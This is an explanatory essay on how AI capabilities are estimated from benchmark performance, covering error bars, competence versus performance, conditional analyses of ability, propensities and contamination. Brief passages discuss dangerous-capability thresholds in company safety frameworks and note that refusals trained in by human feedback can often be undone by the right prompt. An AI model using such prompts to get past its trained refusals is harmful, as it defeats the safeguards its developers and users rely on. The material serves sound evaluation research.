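# Estimating the level of a specific AI capability, compared with measuring performance

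## What a benchmark score measures and what a capability claim adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI systems under common rules to measure and compare them. An item might be a physics problem with one correct answer or a program with a bug to fix. The score is usually the percentage of items on which the system succeeded. A high score on a physics benchmark does not by itself establish that the system can do physics, although readers usually draw that conclusion. The claim also covers problems outside the benchmark.

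Performance is the rate at which a system succeeds on given items under given conditions. For example, "This system solved 84% of the mazes in this set" describes performance. A capability is what a system is able to do, not just what it did on a particular test, and its level is how much of that capability the system has, on some scale. "This system can solve mazes up to ten cells wide" states the level of a capability, and it applies to mazes outside the test set, including ones that don't exist yet.

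Any performance figure is specific to the conditions of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists among these conditions how the evaluator accesses the model (directly or through an assistant's interface), settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), any tools the model may use, and the limit on output length. Changing any of these can change a model's score on the same items.

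A capability is harder to get at, because nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct: they infer it from test results. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives gravity, motivation and intelligence as examples. There is an old worry about constructs, which philosophers call the fallacy of reification: people coin an abstract noun and then treat it as a concrete thing. Burden replies that science does this all the time, and that a construct is justified when people share an understanding of what it means and when its tests really measure it, a requirement that goes by the name of construct validity. Anyone who credits a model with "planning ability" owes both. (Philosophers also disagree about what having a capability amounts to.)

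### Performance as an expected value

Burden's notation makes the content of a score exact. A task M, such as solving mazes, is a set of items μ. A list of parameters fixes each item; for a maze these are its width, its height, the layout of the walls and the position of the goal. When a system π attempts item μ, it produces a response R(π, μ), which is a number: 1 if the system solves the maze within the time limit, say, and 0 if it does not. Many AI systems behave differently from one attempt to the next, so R is random, and Burden defines performance on the item as its expected value:

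ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]

If a system solves a particular maze in seven attempts out of ten over the long run, ψ is 0.7 for that maze. A whole test also needs a distribution p_M, the probability with which each item turns up. The expected score is then the average of ψ over that distribution:

expected score = Σ p_M(μ) · ψ(π, μ), summed over all items μ

The system and its conditions determine ψ, while whoever assembles the test chooses p_M, perhaps to match how often such items occur in the world or to concentrate on the important ones.

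A real benchmark has a limited number of items, so the observed score is an ordinary statistical estimate with an ordinary margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. For items marked simply right or wrong, with a proportion p correct out of n, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A system that gets 70% right on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 64% to 76%. The evaluator needs 800 items to halve that margin. Running the same items repeatedly has limited benefit because it averages out the system's inconsistency on each item but not the variation due to which items were chosen. In Miller's example, where the system's success rates on the items are spread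 evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance.

Even this calculation understates the uncertainty when items come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the simple one. The calculation is also less accurate on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed by simulation that at 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only 92.5% of the time. Grading errors and wrong answer keys are a bigger problem, because all such formulas assume the marks are correct. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. One automatic grader had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.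 After the physicists dealt with faults of this kind in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% on the original 202 questions to 78.7% on 116.

An evaluator also has to decide which quantity to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar items. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark while it can be unclear which would do better on similar questions. Generalized accuracy is still an average over one population of items, so it depends on the mix of items in that population.

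### The same system with two scores

Burden's running maze example shows how much a test's mix of maze sizes can affect the score. In the invented figures below, one system attempts mazes of four sizes, and two tests use those sizes in different proportions.

| Maze size (cells per side) | Success rate of the system | Share of items in Test A | Share of items in Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 5% |
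| 10 | 90% | 40% | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 40 | 5% | 5% | 40% |

On Test A the expected score is 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 84%. On Test B the same sum with the other weights gives about 40%. The score has more than halved, although the system has not changed. With 200 items in each test, the gap would be about ten times its standard error. Error bars would therefore show that the gap is statistically significant, but not that it comes from the tests rather than the system.

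Suppose a second system solves 84% of mazes whatever their size. Test A would not distinguish it from the first system, but on Test B it would score 84% to the first system's 40%. The first system is better for small mazes and the second for large ones, which the Test A scores don't show. NIST describes a milder case in real data. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions, a difference the averages don't show.

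Burden uses the term "performance-oriented evaluation" for reporting the average. In "capability-oriented evaluation", evaluators try to report the properties of the system that produce the pattern in the second column of the table. For mazes, Burden suggests a "size" capability, the largest maze that the system reliably solves. If "reliably" means nine times in ten, the first system's level is 10 cells per side, and both tests would support that figure if they included enough mazes of each size. This agreement would meet Burden's central requirement that the reported capability should not change when the mix of difficulties changes.

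The plain average is still useful. A company that will meet exactly the mix of mazes in Test A needs to know little besides the 84%, and Burden grants that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50% on the same test. Capability-oriented evaluation also takes more work, because the evaluator must know in advance what makes an item hard. An evaluator can count the cells in a maze, but the difficulty of science questions is hard to judge, even for the people who write them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models it tested.

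### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists can't read competence directly from it and have to infer the rules that speakers have mastered. Chomsky's theory described an idealized speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Explaining actual speech requires accounting for those limits as well as competence.

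The psychologist Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Failure alone does not show which is the case. Psychologists who study infants and animals have learned to tell the two apart by removing obstacles that could keep their subjects from showing what they know. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters instead showed them objects resting on a surface or floating in midair, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

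The same method can also confirm that a capability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but the shape of their vocal tract might be the whole reason. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which Firestone considers stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Without such tests, people could use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure by a machine. If a system's defenders blame the answer format, they should be willing to test the system again with a different one.

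Firestone notes that the theoretical status of the distinction is still disputed. It also needs adjustment before it can be applied to AI. Chomsky could set memory aside because he was studying grammar. An evaluator who asks whether a system can plan ten steps ahead has to decide whether a short memory only keeps the system from showing that capability or means that it lacks part of the capability. The evaluator also wants to know how much of the capability the system has, a question that hardly arises for an idealized speaker who knows the language perfectly.

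### What capability claims are for

Scores alone are not enough for most uses of a test, because those uses are predictions. Universities set entrance exams because they expect the results to help predict how applicants will do in later study. Burden argues that AI evaluation works in the same way, because calling a system fit for its purpose means predicting that it will do well enough on items it has not yet met. For a general-purpose system, those items vary endlessly and can combine unrelated demands, such as solving an equation in Latin verse. The number of tests needed to cover such combinations at a fixed density grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary, so nobody can test them all. A capability is meant to connect the tested items to the untested ones, which any such prediction requires.

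Capabilities also explain failures. Burden imagines a chess program that beats the world champion and then loses to an amateur. Its win rate would include both results without explaining either. To fix the program, a developer needs to know what playing the amateur required that playing the champion did not, just as someone fixing a maze solver would want to know whether it handles obstacles badly or explores inefficiently.

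Capability claims matter most in safety rules, where companies write their thresholds as capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "Critical Capability Levels", which Google derives by tracing the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities each one requires. Google uses test results and expert opinion to assess how close a model is to such a level, and acknowledges that the assessment will often be partly subjective. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model, and paused internal work with it that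 did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, after further testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model did meet the threshold. A pass rate was at most part of the evidence for this conclusion, which concerned attacks on systems that no evaluator had included in a test.

### Where the inference can fail

A system can score well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. Suppose every maze in a test has its exit in the bottom right corner. A program that mostly heads down and to the right may score well, then fail when the exit is somewhere else. A program trained on the same mazes may have memorized the routes. In both cases the score is a correct measure of performance on the test, but the prediction that the program will do as well on new mazes is wrong.

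A system can also fail despite having the capability. It may find the route and then write "north" where the grading program accepts only "up". Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read, so the score does not measure its intelligence. One benchmark can produce both undeserved successes and undeserved failures, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests reject working code over details that the instructions never mentioned, and others let incomplete repairs pass. The direction of the error matters a great deal in a safety assessment, because an undeserved success raises a false alarm and an undeserved failure gives false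 reassurance.

Most capabilities have no natural unit for measuring their level. Even the maze solver's level depends on what "reliably" means. It is 10 cells per side if the solver must succeed nine times in ten, and 20 if half the time is enough. A maze of 20 cells per side is twice as wide as one of 10 and has four times as many cells, but we can't infer from either ratio how much more ability it takes to solve. Planning, persuasion and knowledge of physics lack even a measure like side length. Researchers can build a scale from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many systems, or from ratings of what each item demands, but they have to choose the unit either way.

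## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

Evaluators mean different things by "can" in a claim like "this system can solve mazes up to ten cells wide". Many mean that the system would succeed reliably if someone set it up in the right way. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, object that such a system may get its answers right by doing something other than the task, and their definition excludes such cases. Evaluators who borrow from psychology mean a hidden property of the system that causes differences in test results. Some engineers use benchmark scores every day and see no need to assume an underlying property. These readings lead to different verdicts on the same results, for example when a model has memorized the answers or refuses to give them.

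### Success under the right conditions

In Harding and Sharadin's running example, an evaluator wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The evaluator hands Kevin some vases, which are the items, and compares his verdicts with the known answers. The lighting, the time allowed and whether Kevin may touch the glaze are background conditions, which affect how well he does. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt. In an addition test, the numbers 23 and 34 are an item, which the evaluator can turn into "What is 23 + 34?" or many other inputs.

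Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any definition of a capability. One is reliability, because Kevin could judge a single vase correctly by luck. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM could by chance produce any answer that a language model produces, but nobody would conclude that it can do arithmetic or law. The reliability required depends on the capability. For example, a developer may worry about hate speech if the model produces it in any situation at all.

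A definition of capability must also distinguish competence from performance, because scores can change while the capability stays the same. Kevin keeps his skill in a dark room even if he performs worse there, and a better prompt can raise a language model's score without giving it a new skill.

The existential analysis meets both requirements. On this view, a system can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think most machine learning practitioners use it. A model that fails with one prompt may still have the capability, because it may succeed with another.

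The existential analysis fails the third requirement, non-coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorized the labels. Or he might sort them by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In Harding and Sharadin's example for language models, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. In a variant, the user tells it to give a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to give 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

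An evaluator could make the first trick work every time by putting the correct sum in each prompt. The model would then reliably succeed under some conditions, so the existential analysis would imply that it can add.

Kevin's success is coincidental because his method would fail on other vases. Harding and Sharadin accept that it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries if he had memorized every Ming vase in existence or had a rule of thumb that never failed.

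### Success when the system "tries"

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin revive an idea from the philosophy of free will. In 1912, G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something if they would do it upon choosing to. Later philosophers mostly replaced "choosing" with "trying", partly because people do many things without first choosing to (Kittle, 2023, *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*). In Harding and Sharadin's version for AI, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across items when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call output best explained this way "trying", without implying that the model has a will. Carro and colleagues adopt this conditional analysis in their evaluation framework.

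An explanation is good if it predicts what would happen in other circumstances. An evaluator can therefore test an explanation of a model's behavior by checking that the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that was told to output 57 fails because it would also output 57 for 24 + 34. The model that was told to pick a random number fails because its answer is likely to change when the evaluator replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". A model can pass the test even if its answers are wrong. For example, a model that forgets to carry, and so answers 52 to 27 + 35, may still be trying to add.

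Harding and Sharadin build the test into an evaluation protocol:

1. Decide how to test the capability, including what counts as success, and generate many items.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each of them.
3. Turn every item into an input under those conditions, and record the model's output.
4. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, to every output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
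5. Look for a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the items where it tried. If there is one, the model has the capability. If there is none, it does not.

Step 4 deals with prompts that contain the answer, provided the evaluator changes the problem and leaves the old answer in place. Suppose a program writes each addition prompt and inserts the correct sum as a hint. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24 and runs the program again, the hint changes from 57 to 58, and a model that only copies hints would pass because its output changes too. In general, Harding and Sharadin advise looking for inputs on which doing the task and doing the suspected alternative would give different outputs.

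Discarding outputs can bias the sample. Suppose, for example, that a model is tested on 200 sums, 150 with short numbers and 50 with long ones. It gets 147 of the short sums right. On the long ones, its answers change with every rewording of the question, and it gets 5 right. The test for trying would discard the long sums, leaving a success rate of 98%, although the rate on the whole test is 76%. If the model was doing something other than adding on the long sums, 98% is the fairer figure. If it was adding but made mistakes, the evaluator has discarded its failures. Fixing the test in advance, as the protocol requires, prevents evaluators from choosing a test that gives the result they want, but it does not prevent this bias. Harding and Sharadin say that the evidence becomes weaker as the protocol discards more outputs, and they warn against ability claims in areas where a model "tries"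 on only a narrow range of items. In this example, the results support the claim that the model can add short numbers.

A deeper objection is that behavior alone does not determine which task an output is an attempt at. The model that forgets to carry could be adding badly, or it could be perfectly performing a different operation, addition without carrying. In the first case, it has tried to add and often failed, so it cannot add. In the second, step 4 removes all its outputs, leaving nothing to judge. Harding and Sharadin grant that behavior does not settle which explanation is best, and that their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behavior in all conditions. They also grant that the test does not suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator has few irrelevant changes to try. In such cases they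 recommend altering the model's internal representations to see how the output changes.

More testing can still rule out some rival explanations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that heuristics, rules of thumb that are often right, don't explain success across a wide range of possible circumstances. Each new kind of circumstance in which the model succeeds rules out some heuristics, even if an evaluator can never rule out all of them.

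### A missed putt and a bowl of red candy

Philosophers have found many counterexamples to the idea that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. In a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, but he still seems to have been able to.

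Harding and Sharadin's definition avoids most of this problem because it requires reliable success, not success every time. A golfer who holes 19 out of 20 such putts can hole them. Austin meant something narrower, that he could have holed that very putt in exactly the conditions he faced. Nobody can repeat a putt exactly, but an evaluator can often rerun a model on the same item under the same settings. If the model succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, then in a plain sense it could have succeeded in the other five. Kittle notes that Austin also separated the "can" of ability from the "can" of opportunity. An excellent swimmer tied to a chair has the ability to swim but not the opportunity. Most claims about AI capabilities are about general ability, like the claim that the swimmer can swim.

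Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is harder to answer. In Kittle's version, Larry is offered a bowl of red candy and has a pathological aversion to it. He would succeed if he tried to take a piece, but he can't take one because the aversion makes him unable to try. Harding and Sharadin describe a parallel case for AI. Developers commonly train models on human judgments of their answers, which makes the models much less likely to produce hate speech. If this training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the capability.

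Harding and Sharadin point to a repair of the conditional analysis that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 for human abilities. On their account, a person can do something if some action is practically available to them and trying that action would typically lead to their doing it. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's availability to a language model by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. The perfectly trained model has no available action that leads to hate speech, so it lacks the capability. Kittle argues that the repair does not overcome Lehrer's objection, and opposes any revival of the conditional analysis.

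"Whenever it tries, it succeeds" is trivially true of a system that never tries. If step 4 discards everything, the protocol has produced no evidence for or against the capability, and the evaluator should report that instead of a verdict.

### Where the model ends and its conditions begin

All these definitions require someone to decide what counts as part of the system and what counts as its conditions. A language model is, at its core, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every token that could come next. Producing a written answer also requires a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a procedure for choosing tokens from the scores. A commercial product adds hidden instructions, filters and tools.

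Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model. They treat everything else as background conditions because evaluators change it from one test to another. They regard this choice as a convention. In their view, anything that stays fixed in all evaluations can reasonably count as part of the model, and an elaborate enough scaffold (the prompts, tools and software around a model) makes a new model.

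The line between the system and its background conditions determines what to conclude when the scaffold performs the task. Suppose a model answers addition problems by sending the numbers to a calculator. Its requests change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they pass the behavioral test. If the calculator is part of the system, the system can add. If the calculator is a background condition, the existential analysis still implies that the model can add, because it reliably gives the right sum under some conditions. It is more accurate to say that the model can turn a question into the right request and the calculator can add. If an evaluator reports only the model's name, readers can't tell whether the score measures the system's ability to add or the model's ability to make the right request.

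A scaffold can also hide a capability. If a perfect filter stops every harmful answer before a user sees it, the product cannot produce harmful text, but the model inside it still can. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. People can't break that vase while it is wrapped, but they are still able to break vases. They call what a system can do in a particular setting a deployment-specific ability. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who only handled vases Kevin had memorized, he would have the ability the job needs without being able to judge an unfamiliar vase. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the notation f|_A ≈ g for limited claims like this, meaning that model f behaves approximately like the ideal function g on the set of inputs A. In Kevin's case, A is the set of vases he has memorized.

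The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one and hinder another. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing each model under the conditions in which it does best. The requirement that the model be trying rules out creating those conditions by putting the answer in the prompt.

### Capabilities as hidden causes

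The existential and conditional analyses give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system has a capability. Burden wants to know how much of it the system has, and defines capabilities as latent factors in a system that cause differences in its test performance. Burden thinks this broadly agrees with Harding and Sharadin. Burden builds on the work of José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. Having more of the property never makes success less likely, and whether a system succeeds depends on how much of it the system has and how much the test item demands.

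This view explains several of the hard cases in terms of demands. An item that includes its answer demands no addition, so success on it is not evidence that the system can add. Correct answers can also come from memory rather than skill, and evaluators can tell the two apart by using items the system has not seen. Austin's putt fits this view too, because a high level of capability makes success likely but does not guarantee it. In the scaffold case, evaluators still have to decide what counts as part of the system.

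Describing a capability as a hidden cause again raises the worry about reification, because a hidden cause sounds like a concrete thing. Burden thinks that some constructs are more valid than others. Physicists assign an object's center of mass a location, and the calculations work, whereas "Nature abhors a vacuum" is much less valid. For AI, Burden stresses predictive validity, or how well a construct predicts future results. Predictive validity supports using constructs but does not show that they are causes, since a center of mass is useful in predictions whether or not anyone thinks of it as a cause.

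The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that a construct really exist and that differences in it cause differences in test results. Freiesleben (2026) disputes the causal claim in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He thinks it may be defensible for people, whose reasoning is plausibly tied to biological mechanisms, but finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. He argues that research locating the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, which a defender of the claim could cite, has mostly explained narrow behaviors, such as addition or the handling of one landmark, and not anything as broad as reasoning. If the defender instead equates the capability with the behavior itself, the capability no longer causes anything, since doing well on one kind of test does not cause a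 model to do well on another.

Freiesleben considers talk about AI capabilities justified if it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. In this account, a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to particular tasks and to other capabilities, such as memory.

An experiment by Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, shows how much the estimate of a hidden factor can depend on the evaluator's assumptions. They gave seven openly available language models eight kinds of task and analyzed the same answers with different statistical models. In one analysis, only weak social reasoning could explain poor results on movie recommendations. Another analysis included world knowledge as a further skill that could explain some of those results, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Anyone who says that weak social reasoning caused the failures therefore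 needs evidence for the assumed list of skills as well as for the scores.

### Scores with nothing behind them

One way to avoid these difficulties is to equate capability with measured performance. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) does this by defining capability as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which makes it directly observable. Jo and Wilson describe a related view, which they oppose, in which benchmarks are engineering tools. On this view, developers need a number that is easy to compute and that everyone computes in the same way, and they can accept some doubt about what it measures as long as it correlates with usefulness in practice. This attitude has a long history. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), predictive benchmarks originally served to shift attention from broad claims about general intelligence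 to narrow, concrete problems.

The best evidence for the deflationary view comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to compare models. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* reports that when Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different and messy dataset, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the ranking stayed the same and concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Developers could therefore choose the better design without knowing what the accuracy figure meant.

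Rankings are less dependable for language models. Developers train them on huge collections of text from the internet, and a worse model can rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. The Max Planck essay proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

Many decisions also depend on a capability's level. Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass, which only has to point the right way, and contrasts it with a certificate, which has to justify trust in a system. A team that misreads a benchmark during development may lose a training cycle, but if a regulator wrongly clears a system, the people harmed by the mistake had no part in the measurement. OpenAI could not have decided whether its Astra model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity just by learning that it outranked another model.

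Jo and Wilson also reply that anyone who reports an average, even an engineer, has already decided which differences are noise. If the evaluator uses a single wording for each question, the score represents the model's general success only if other wordings would give about the same result, and language models are known to be sensitive to wording. Jo and Wilson accept quick benchmarks but want engineers to state such assumptions, because other people will use the scores for other purposes. The deflationary view is enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model on a fixed test, but it gives no reason to expect the same score on different items.

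### What success and failure can show

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity and that failing one doesn't prove its absence. In Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a system has a capability if there is at least one set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds, and not by coincidence. It lacks the capability only if there is no such set. Further testing can therefore show that the capability is present by finding one such set, but an evaluator who has tried fifty prompts without success has ruled out only fifty of an unlimited number of sets.

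A negative result means only that the model did not show the capability under the conditions tried. In step 5 of the protocol, the evaluator goes further and concludes that the model lacks the capability, after trying only several of the sets of conditions that the definition covers.

The asymmetry also applies to levels. If a program reliably solves unfamiliar mazes 20 cells wide, its level is at least 20. If it fails at 40, its level in those conditions is below 40, but a different prompt or more time might raise the result. The deflationary definition has no such asymmetry, because failing under the stated protocol is the same as lacking the capability under that protocol.

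Success can mislead too. It is evidence of a capability only if the evaluator has ruled out coincidence, and an explanation that nobody thought to test may turn up later. Failure is some evidence that a capability is missing, but *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people can still credit a system with the capability if they have a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the capability's absence. For example, a language model may fail to count the letters in a word because it receives text as tokens, not letters. An evaluator can check this explanation by putting spaces between the letters. If the model still fails without the obstacle, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability, as with Nim and sign language.

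### Capability and propensity

A model may fail to do something because it doesn't try. Harding and Sharadin use this to explain how training on human judgments affects harmful capabilities. The training makes a model try less often, but for most capabilities it has little effect on how well the model does when it tries, and the right prompt can often bring the behavior back. Asking a model to reason step by step, by contrast, raises its chance of success without affecting whether it tries. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often a model tries as a separate figure. If a model refuses every request for malware, the refusals don't show whether it is good at writing malware.

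Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way a propensity, and they measure it differently from a capability. More capability never hurts, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance is the best option. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, and an overcautious one takes the $10. To succeed on this item, a system needs a risk aversion between −3 and 1 on their scale.

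Their formula for the chance of success is

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's propensity, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper edges of the band, and a controls how steeply the chance falls at the edges. A is a constant that makes the chance 100% in the middle of the band. The researchers also make the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance at the edges close to one half. For the gamble, starting from a steepness of 1, the formula gives 100% at a risk aversion of −1, about 54% at the upper edge and about 4% at 3. If there is no upper edge, the last factor becomes 1 and only σ(a(θ − b_l)) remains. This is a standard curve for capabilities, where the chance of success keeps rising with θ, so mathematically a capability is a propensity whose band has no upper edge.

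To test the method, the researchers wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that models would rarely get them wrong for lack of capability. They then instructed twelve language models to lean one way or the other to different degrees. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed and the measured tendency was at least 0.9. Instructions could thus shift a model's propensity a long way without changing the model itself. But one model's introversion hardly followed the instructions, with a correlation of 0.12. Another model, Llama 3.2, was strongly risk-seeking without any instructions, with a measured propensity of −2.79.

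The researchers also checked whether propensities help predict success on ordinary tests. They trained programs to predict whether a model would answer each item correctly, using ratings of the capabilities the item demands. Adding ratings for propensities slightly improved the predictions on benchmarks the programs had not seen. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.019 across the twelve models, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On new items from benchmarks the programs had seen, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The benchmarks were question-and-answer tests such as law school and college admission exams. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in social settings and in long tasks that a system carries out by itself, but they have not tested this.

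## High scores without the capability

A model can try on every item of a test and still score higher than its capability justifies. It may have guessed or memorized some of the answers. It may have used a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the test without requiring the capability that the evaluator wants to measure. Or its developer may have given it more practice at that kind of test than other models had. Evaluators have a control for each of these. Most of the controls, like Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, change something that would affect the result under one explanation but not under the other.

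### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, even a system that knows nothing gets some answers right. Suppose a system can work out the answer to a fraction k of the items and picks blindly among m options on the rest. Blind picks are right one time in m, so the fraction of correct answers is

p = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives the correction for chance:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options and 70% correct, k, the share of items the system can answer without guessing, is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. Out of 100 items, it could answer 60 and guessed on the other 40, getting 10 of those right. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.75, which raises it from 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points on 200 items.

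Correcting for guessing matters more when a question has fewer options. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models whether given examples were true instances of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. The models got a little over 72% right. Guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the corrected score is only 45%.

The formula assumes that a system either knows the answer or has no idea, but often it has partial knowledge. If a system knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other item, it gets half of those right and also scores 70%. Misconceptions have the opposite effect. If a system knows 70% of the answers and falls for a tempting wrong option on all the others, it scores 70% too, and the correction would wrongly lower that to 60%. A system that scores 70% can therefore know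 anywhere from 40% to 70% of the answers, depending on what it does when it doesn't know.

The wording of the options can also give the answer away, for example if the correct one is usually the longest. An evaluator can check by hiding the questions and showing a system only the options. If it still picks the right one 40% of the time, the baseline should be 40% rather than 25%. A score of 70% then implies that the system knows the answers to (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 50%, of the items. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the system also picks the right option 40% of the time on the items it doesn't know.

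Asking for open answers removes most of the problem, since a blind guess at the sum of two large numbers is almost never right. A halfway measure is to leave out the list of options and compare the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) does this with MMLU, a large test of knowledge in many subjects. The model no longer has to choose a letter, which helps because small models tend to favor option A. But there are still four candidate answers, so guessing would still be right 25% of the time.

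### Items the system has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. The natural way to check for it is to write new items and see whether the score falls, but a fall is evidence of contamination only if the new items are no harder than the old ones. The best-known experiment of this kind was designed with great care to meet that condition.

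GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024, the top models had reported scores above 95%. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 2,108 new problems in the same style without help from any language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded every problem where the answers differed. After further checks, they chose 1,205 problems for the new set, GSM1k, with answers about as large as GSM8k's because models do worse with bigger numbers.

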